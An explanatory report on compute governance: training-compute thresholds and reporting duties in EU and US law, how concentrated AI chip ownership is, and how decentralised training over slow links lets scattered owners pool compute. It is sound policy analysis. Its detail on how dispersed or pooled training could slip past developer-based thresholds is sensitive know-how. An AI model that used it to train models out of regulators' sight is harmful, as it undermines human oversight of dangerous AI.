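# Dispersed ownership of computing power and the oversight of dangerous AI training

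## How governments find out about large training runs

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through compute, which means both the computing power that trains or runs AI models and the chips that supply it. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written requirements for developers who use more than a set amount of compute. The aim is for authorities to learn about the models most likely to cause serious harm early enough for them to intervene.

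These duties are easiest to enforce when a few companies own most of the compute. Some people want many independent parties to own it instead, because a company or ruler with most of the world's compute might dominate everyone else. How much these two aims conflict depends on what the existing rules cover, which depends on what training a large model requires.

### What a training run uses

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Before training, these numbers are close to random. The developer's software splits any text in the training data into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs a batch of data through the network, compares the network's predictions with the right answers, shifts every parameter slightly in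 the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. A training run is this process for one model, or for a major new version of one, and it can take months.

Engineers measure a training run by how much arithmetic it takes. One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition, multiplication or similar step. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens the total for a run to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, would then be the speedometer reading. The two are easy to mix up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines the FLOPs in American bills as operations per second, but the thresholds in those bills are total operations.

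For a language model there is a simple estimate of the total:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. A model with 10 billion parameters (10^10) that trains on 1 trillion tokens (10^12) therefore takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, and one with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26.

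The estimate is rough. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N should count only that fraction. The formula also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the software rewards good results. But a developer knows N and D before the run starts, because it has to choose them.

From a total in FLOP one can work out how many chips a developer needs. Take a chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of the top speed. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, and in that time one chip performs

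10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The 10-billion-parameter model needs about 19 such chips for the 90 days, which fit into three ordinary servers. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 chips, and a run of 10^26 about 32,000. Doubling the time halves the number of chips, and faster chips also reduce it, so these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. That is accurate enough for a regulator, because three servers can stand in a university basement, whereas 32,000 chips need a purpose-built data centre and tens of megawatts of electricity. The chips also need fast links to form a cluster, a group of chips that works as one machine.

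### Why compute stands in for danger

Regulators want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or escape its developer's control. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, and later tests may miss some of them. Training compute is a cruder measure, but it is available earlier. It is a number that leaves little room for judgement, and developers can estimate it before training and inspectors can verify it afterwards. Large runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities, small companies and individual researchers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this exemption among the main advantages of using compute.

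*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, provides the physical side of the argument. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and one person's copy takes nothing from another's. Chips, however, are physical objects that sit in one place and draw power, and their owners can refuse to let others use them. The paper also stresses that chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits each depend on a small number of companies.

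Compute is less closely linked to capability than to chips. Researchers have found that loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions, falls fairly smoothly as training compute increases, if data and parameters increase to match. These regular relations are called scaling laws. Abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the total in the worked example.

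Some researchers dispute that such jumps are real, arguing that steady progress looks sudden when a test gives no credit for nearly right answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate, since a nearly right answer to a sum is still wrong. Whichever side is right, nobody can predict the number of FLOP at which a particular dangerous ability will appear, so any legal threshold is partly a guess. The article therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having some way to update it.

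Such a filter misses some dangerous models. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow systems, for example in military use, could do great harm with little compute. Better algorithms add to the problem by reducing the compute needed for any given ability. Research cited in the law-review article estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months.

### Who has to tell whom

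Lawmakers and their advisers have built three kinds of duty on compute, and the main difference between them is who has to come forward.

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP set in law. A developer that uses more than this to train a model must write a safety framework, test the model, publish some of the results and answer to a named agency. The developer calculates the total and decides whether the law applies, so an agency that doubts the answer needs another source of information, such as a whistleblower, a published estimate or a data centre large enough to notice.

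When a developer rents its compute, know-your-customer checks make the cloud provider, which owns the chips, a source of information about large training runs. The provider must establish who the customer is, as a bank does when it opens an account, and in some schemes it must also tell the government when a customer uses enough compute for a large training run. The government then relies less on the customer's honesty. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have placed obligations on compute providers as well as developers, but according to CSIS, its successor in California and the New York law place them only on developers. The federal Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies in January 2024.

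Reporting duties cover both events and hardware. A developer may have to notify an authority before it starts a training run or after a serious failure of a model. The owner of a cluster may have to declare it, including its location and speed, even if no one has trained anything on it yet. Statutes often combine a reporting duty with a threshold that determines who must report. However, a duty to declare clusters can stand alone, and it applies to people who own chips but don't develop models.

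President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had all of these. Companies had to inform the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total capacity. A cluster counted as large if it was in a single data centre, had fast networking between its machines, and could perform 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of the chips in the example above, which at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The order also told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the order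 on taking office in January 2025.

### The law in December 2026

Since then the states have done most of the American lawmaking. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Illinois SB 315 was still unsigned in June 2026, but by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois among the three states with enacted laws. Congress has a bill before it, and Europe already has a regulation, with a compute threshold ten times lower.

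| Law or proposal | Compute line (FLOP) | Test of company size | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Varies with severity, under the code of practice | Law since 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties | 15 days | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties | 72 hours | Signed December 2025 |
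| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue, for the heavier duties | 72 hours | Enacted 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and spending, for the heavier duties | 72 hours | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | Revenue or spending, for all duties | 15 days | Company proposal, June 2026 |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because developers allocate compute well in advance, the notice can be due before the run finishes or even begins. The provider may argue that its model is harmless despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers dangerous. Providers of models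 with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to do so. CSIS concludes that the European regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

The three state laws share a similar structure, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation in Washington. All developers of models above 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers, which the laws define by revenue, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep their ownership filings current, and Illinois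 requires outside audits. None of the obligations in the comparison requires a developer to announce a training run before it starts or to declare a cluster, so an American state learns of a large model mainly when its developer publishes something or reports a safety incident.

The federal bill keeps most of this. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released earlier in the summer. The draft had allowed 15 days for incident reports and had no ownership filings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has moved towards New York and Illinois on both points. It sorts developers into tiers:

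- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has begun to. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must file a disclosure statement every year, naming its owners, and may not develop or operate a frontier model without one. Normally every three months, it must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.
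- A very large frontier developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, and must submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

The yearly statement identifies the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contact persons, but contains nothing about planned runs or chips. The quarterly summary concerns models that the developer is already using. So even if Congress passed the bill unchanged, the government would have a register of large developers but not of training runs or compute.

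The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute and monetary thresholds, taking into account advances in algorithms, but not lower them. This seems odd given the reasons for using compute in the first place. If algorithms improve, a model of a given ability takes fewer FLOP to train, so a threshold meant to capture models with that ability should come down. There is also a case for raising the threshold, because ordinary commercial models keep growing and a fixed threshold would eventually cover many that pose no special risk.

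It is unclear whether the bill will become law. LegiScan's legislative database entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that H.R. 9925 was introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. It is also unclear how a federal law would affect state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the laws of California, New York and Illinois most.

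Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published its own proposal in June, addressed mainly to the federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as the European one, equivalent to about 3,200 chips running for 90 days. It is lower than the thresholds in the state laws and the federal bill, so it would cover models that they miss, but the financial test excludes some of these. A group that trained a model of 10^25 FLOP on a modest budget would have no obligations under the proposal, however capable the model was. Anthropic concedes that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

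The laws also differ in what they count. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from broad data. The EU AI Act counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning on special tasks and generating artificial training data. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. The method of counting could therefore determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

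### What the instruments take for granted

These duties work only if an overseer (any authority charged with detecting hazardous training runs) can tell who might owe a report. At present that is not difficult. In 2026, when the federal government wanted to examine models before their release, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Starting with these five companies made sense because so few had the means to train such models.

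Sastry and colleagues explain why the number is small. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few suppliers can provide, running in a high-performance cluster inside a large data centre that uses a lot of power. If that is right, anyone able to cross a high threshold has already signed large contracts and built a conspicuous data centre. The American texts rely on the same assumption when they reserve their heavier duties for companies with large revenues. The FRONTIER Act adds the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to its own, but it counts only firms under common control as affiliates, so independent parties that worked together would each be tested on their own revenue and spending.

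Oversight of developers and cloud providers rests mostly on the fact that few firms own enough advanced chips to matter. That concentration depends on money, business strategy and government policy, so it can change much faster than the concentration of chipmaking, which depends on factories and machine tools. Few firms would still make advanced chips even if a million different people bought them. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance, and they include spreading AI development more widely, across and within countries, among its possible uses, so they do not treat concentrated ownership as something to protect.

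## What it means to spread compute among many owners

"Dispersed compute" can mean that many parties own the chips, that the chips are in many places, that many people decide what runs on them, or that many customers can rent them. Dispersed ownership concerns only legal title, so it exists when many independent parties own the compute, wherever the machines are. These distinctions matter for oversight because compute thresholds apply to developers, know-your-customer checks to cloud providers, and duties to declare clusters to whoever possesses the chips. One kind of dispersal can therefore make one duty harder to enforce without affecting another.

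### Owners, sites, control and access

Google owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, compiles a list of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. By the end of May 2026, Google had chips running at more than a dozen American sites on that list, from Oregon to Ohio, and the largest held about 310,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit analysts use to add up chips of different kinds. Google's compute is geographically dispersed, so a power cut in one state would stop only part of it, but a single company owns it and decides how it is used. According to Epoch AI, Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use a large part of it because Google rents that part to other firms or needs it for other products.

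Many owners can also share one building. In a colocation centre, each customer brings its own machines and the operator supplies space, power and cooling. An inspector would have one address to visit, but would have to ask each owner what its machines were doing. By contrast, when a technology company owns a single installation jointly with investors, the company normally chooses what to run on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some of xAI's data centres have other part-owners, such as property developers or outside investors, and that Meta's planned Hyperion site will too.

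Suppose a government built a public data centre and gave every citizen a share. Millions of people would own it, but a board or manager would still allocate the chips. If the board gave all of them to one project, the shareholders might hear about it only afterwards.

The closest existing example is probably the European Union's network of AI Factories, which spreads access to public compute but not ownership of it. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a plan for 19 of them, each with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, for small and medium-sized companies, researchers and start-ups. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a full-sized Factory that did nothing else could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and one of 10^26 in just under four months. A start-up using 500 of its chips would need more than a year and a half for the smaller run. How much any user can do therefore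 depends on how the Factory's managers allocate its chips.

Home computers have many owners and are spread across many sites. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, had about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The volunteers kept their machines and could leave at any time, but the project's scientists chose the simulations. Control was therefore partly central, even though ownership was about as dispersed as it can be.

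Access to computing power can change while its owners and buildings stay the same. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which acquired xAI, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. More developers can now train on those machines, although the chips have not been sold. Meta also owns a very large fleet of chips but has no cloud division to rent it out.

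Renting also divides control between owner and user. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana. Anthropic decides which models to train there, but Amazon could decline to renew its contract. An overseer would learn different things from each company, because Amazon knows how many chips Anthropic has and Anthropic knows what they are computing.

### Distributed and decentralised training

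Similar confusion arises over training one model on machines in different places. Kryś and colleagues found that policy discussions often mix up two practices, which they propose to call distributed and decentralised training. In distributed training, a central organisation coordinates the process across several distant sites. Decentralised training uses compute that a community contributes, without a central coordinator. Engineers used to call any run on more than one chip "distributed", but that definition now covers every large run.

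The paper also sorts training runs by how many parties contribute compute and how many places it stands in:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 | GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | No known example | INTELLECT-1 |

xAI trained Grok 3 at a single site, whereas OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5. INTELLECT-1 is a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, trained on chips that stood on different continents and communicated over ordinary internet connections. It matches the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The paper has only a question mark for several parties with compute in one place. The tenants of a colocation centre could fill that gap if they trained a model together.

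The motives differ as well. Large companies split a run between sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity at a single site. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and they cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. They expect distributed training to help the leading companies get round this limit and so strengthen their lead. The start-ups working on decentralised training want nearly the opposite. They want communities to pool enough compute to build and own models that rival those of the big companies.

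However, the definitions and the grid don't quite match, because the grid is based on the number of parties and places, while the definitions depend on whether anyone coordinates the work. If a hundred universities lent their chips to a joint project with one director, their run would sit next to INTELLECT-1 on the grid, but it would be distributed by the definitions, like GPT-4.5, because it has a central coordinator. INTELLECT-1 is also an imperfect example of decentralised training, since no training protocol is fully decentralised yet, according to the paper.

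The broader term "pooled run" is more useful for questions about ownership. It means a single training run that uses compute belonging to several owners, with or without a coordinator. The universities' project and INTELLECT-1 are both pooled runs, but a run at ten Google sites is not. Whether a pooled run has a coordinator still matters, because an overseer can question a coordinator and, if necessary, order it to stop.

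### How concentrated compute is

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* put the world's AI compute at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centres, such as New Carlisle, each held about 300,000, or just under 2% of the total. Epoch AI now estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were in operation.

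SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is now the largest site by compute, with about 1.1 million. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre, which is probably one of the largest in China. New Carlisle is slightly bigger by electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which also cautions that a whole site need not serve one training run or one user.

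Colossus 2 had roughly 3.5% of the world's compute in July 2026 and has a little over 2% now, much the same as the largest site's share a year ago. These estimates rest on Josh You (2026), *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it rose from 20.2 million at the end of 2025 to about 32 million by the middle of 2026, and should be near 50 million by the end of the year. Dividing Colossus 2's 1.1 million by the 2025 stock gives more than 5%, which is too high because the site's figure is from mid-2026.

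Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. These figures assign rented compute to the cloud company rather than the customer, and they sometimes credit one company with chips it owns jointly with investors, so they are a better guide to which companies control the hardware than to who legally owns it.

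Over the longer term, ownership has shifted away from the public sector. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of the compute in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three-quarters of the compute was located in the United States and 15% in China, although a machine's users may be in another country.

The laboratories that use the most compute do not necessarily own the most. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate, more than any other laboratory, but owned very little of that compute. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million, less than two-fifths of the compute in operation. Each had far more than it needed to cross any threshold in current law. SpaceXAI, with the least,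 had about 19 times the compute needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

If the five biggest owners hold 71% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, everyone else owns about 5.9 million, which is also substantial. Much of that belongs to other large companies, including SpaceX, CoreWeave and Chinese firms, rather than to many small owners. Still, ownership could become much more concentrated than it is now, or less concentrated.

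For an overseer, the size of the data centres may matter more than the number of owners. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China slow AI development under a deal that each could verify. The plan relies on an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that a country could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, reports that the group thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because giant data centres are hard to hide and the chipmakers' customer records would lead to most of the rest.

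Both estimates come from people whose plan depends on them, and outsiders have located much less of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered only 26% of global capacity in March 2026. The higher figures could still be right, because a government can demand sales records and declarations, and Epoch concentrates on the largest sites. But a data centre that could be declared has not necessarily been located. The remainder is not trivial either, since 1.5% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 was about 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs over 90 days.

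Neither estimate is about owners. If SpaceX sold Colossus 2 to a thousand investors tomorrow, a satellite would see it just as well.

### Dividing a million chips

An example with a million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2 has, can show how dispersing legal ownership affects a large training run. That is a lot of compute, but no longer a remarkable amount. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much in Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

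Now divide the million equally among n owners. As in the earlier example, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. The number of owners who must cooperate to reach a total of T FLOP in that time is

k = T × n / (10^6 × 3.1 × 10^21), rounded up to a whole number.

| Equal owners | Chips each | FLOP each in 90 days | Owners needed for 10^25 | Owners needed for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
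| 20 | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 4 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 3.1 × 10^21 | about 3,200 | about 32,000 |

The calculation makes two simplifications, neither of which changes the pattern. It ignores any loss from linking machines that belong to different people, which could be considerable. It also uses a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, which is the speed Epoch uses to convert other chips to H100-equivalents. A developer who trained entirely with 8-bit numbers would therefore need about half as many owners.

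In every row, the run takes the same share of the chips, about 0.3% for 10^25 FLOP and 3% for 10^26, but the number of owners who have to agree to it changes. With 20 owners, any one of them can do the run without the others' agreement, and the overseer has to watch 20 parties instead of one. Dispersal on this scale limits the dominance of any single owner but does not stop an owner from training a dangerous model.

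As ownership spreads, the number of parties an overseer has to worry about individually first rises, and falls only once each holding is too small to pass the training threshold. If the million chips are divided equally, each owner can pass 10^26 FLOP alone when there are no more than 31 owners, and 10^25 when there are no more than 311. The whole stock at the end of 2025 would have let about 630 equal owners each pass 10^26 alone. Ownership would be far less concentrated than it is now if 600 companies and governments shared all AI compute equally, but any of them could still train a model above the American threshold without a partner.

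An owner with few chips can train for longer instead of pooling chips with others, but only up to a point. An owner of 1,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP alone in about 290 days. Reaching 10^26 would take almost eight years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date. The owner of a single chip would need about 790 years to reach even 10^25.

Real holdings are also unequal, so counting owners is of little use without knowing the size of the largest holding. If one company owns 100,000 of the million chips and 900,000 people own one each, there are 900,001 owners, but the company can still carry out three runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time using only its own chips.

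Dispersing compute makes a large training run harder for one owner acting alone, but its effect on safety depends on how small the holdings are and how easily people can pool them. Thirty-three companies could agree on a joint project in an ordinary contract. If they all rented out their chips, one customer could assemble the same compute without any agreement among the owners. Tens of thousands of households would be harder to organise, and any participant might reveal the project. Still, Folding@home attracted far more machines than that. Epoch AI calculates that a network running at Folding@home's peak speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, although Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads.

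The chips in the public data centre with a million shareholders would already be in one place, so nobody would have to pool them. A manager who controlled all of them could start a run of 10^26 FLOP without asking the shareholders. Under a compute threshold, the centre would therefore count as one developer, however many people owned it.

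## Whether scattered owners can train one large model together

The division of a million chips did not account for the loss from linking machines that belong to different people. With ordinary training methods, that loss is too large for scattered owners to train a big model together. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train over slow connections, and several open projects have used them to make working models. The largest took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold. How large pooled runs can become depends on how much quality they lose as more sites join and how many chips people will contribute.

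### Why distance slows training

Inside a data centre, the simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the current batch. It then calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how changing that parameter would affect the model's error. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. No group can start the next batch until all the groups have exchanged gradients.

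Epoch AI worked out what this would mean over home internet for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its training took 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 32 bits per parameter, one gradient is about 2.1 × 10^13 bits, and each participant has to transfer that amount twice, once out and once in. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, so one update takes

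2 × 2.1 × 10^13 / (6 × 10^7) ≈ 7 × 10^5 seconds, or about 8 days.

All 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, almost all of it spent waiting for data. Data centres avoid this with special cables. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the start-up Pluralis Research, reports link speeds of tens of gigabytes a second between machines and hundreds inside a machine.

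Working in lockstep also makes a run fragile, because one failed chip stops all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B used 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A data centre has spare machines and can restart from a saved copy of the model. Volunteers' computers drop out far more often, and the organisers can't order replacements.

### Training apart, then averaging

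Much of the current work descends from a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it at Google DeepMind from federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model on their own data. One round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps, for example 500, without contacting the others.
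3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round, and sends out these differences.
4. The sites or a central server average the differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site replaces its own copy with the updated one, and the next round begins.

With M sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m),

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_m is site m's copy at the end. In the simplest version the new shared model is θ_old − Δ, which is just the average of the copies. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.96, its new value is 0.93. Douillard and colleagues got better results by adding momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

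This method could fail because the copies drift apart while they train on different data, and the average of two good models can be a bad one. But in the main experiment, eight sites that exchanged data only every 500 steps ended with a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The result held even when each site had a different kind of text. Waiting longer between exchanges did some harm, with perplexity 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50.

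These models were tiny, with 60 to 400 million parameters. If the method worked equally well for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, exchanging data 500 times less often would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

### Sending less and waiting less

Ten years is still far too long, so developers also compress what the sites send. They can round each number to fewer bits (quantisation) or send only the largest changes (sparsification). To limit the error this causes, each site usually records what it left out and adds it to later messages.

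*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of compression. Its software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each, or one in 64. Each change takes 14 bits (2 for its value and 12 for its position in the block), compared with 32 for an uncompressed number. This makes the message 64 × 32 / 14 ≈ 146 times smaller. The sites exchanged data only every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less than ordinary data parallelism would require. The same reduction would cut the 5,000 years to about 14 months, though nobody has tried it on a model of that size over home connections.

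Sites can also keep computing while their messages travel. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard and others, 2025) describes a method that divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time, which spreads the traffic evenly instead of sending everything in a burst. After sending a fragment, a site continues training and merges the reply a few steps later, which barely reduces the model's quality if the delay is short.

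All these versions still require the sites to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) removed that requirement. Each site trains at its own speed and reports its progress to a central program, the synchroniser. Once a minimum number of sites have reported, which can be as few as one, the synchroniser waits briefly for any others that are nearly ready and then updates a fragment. Sites that have processed more data count for more in the average, and a site that fails misses some updates and catches up later.

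In a test with eight sites and two generations of Google's chips, the hardware did useful work only 84% of the time when training waited for every site. Without waiting, this rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the grace period, the hardware stayed fully busy and the score was 37.0.

With eight sites, the method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. If 1.2 million chips each failed once a year, there would be a failure about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of those conditions, eight decoupled sites would still get 88% of the possible useful work from the hardware, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can shrink when chips fail and grow back afterwards.

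*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, also describes a real run in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Those links are at least 30 times as fast as a home upload connection, and Google ran every site, so this was distributed training by a single company rather than a pooled run. The work is still relevant to scattered owners, who have to deal with slow links, mixed hardware and machines that drop out without warning.

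### Splitting the model itself

With DiLoCo and its successors, each site needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, that rules out almost every home computer. The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes some text and sends its intermediate results to the second, which processes them further and passes them on. The last machine compares the prediction with the right answer, and the corrections travel back along the chain.

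It needs more frequent communication than DiLoCo because data cross the internet for every small batch. It is practical partly because, as a model's layers get wider, the arithmetic grows with the square of the width but the traffic grows only in proportion to it, so bigger models spend relatively less time communicating. Compressing the intermediate results also helps, and Avraham and colleagues reduced them about a hundredfold.

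The Pluralis-8B run is the best demonstration so far that scattered owners can train one large model on ordinary hardware. The model's 8.6 billion parameters were split into seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each stage. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of pooled computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. In smaller experiments, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging. Pluralis has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer cards.

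No contributor to Pluralis-8B ever held the complete model. But Pluralis saved copies of the model on its own services and ran the program that admitted machines and assigned them to stages.

### What pooled runs have produced

The table lists the main open projects, plus a model Meta trained conventionally. The FLOP figures use the earlier estimate of 6 × N × D. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

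| Model | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
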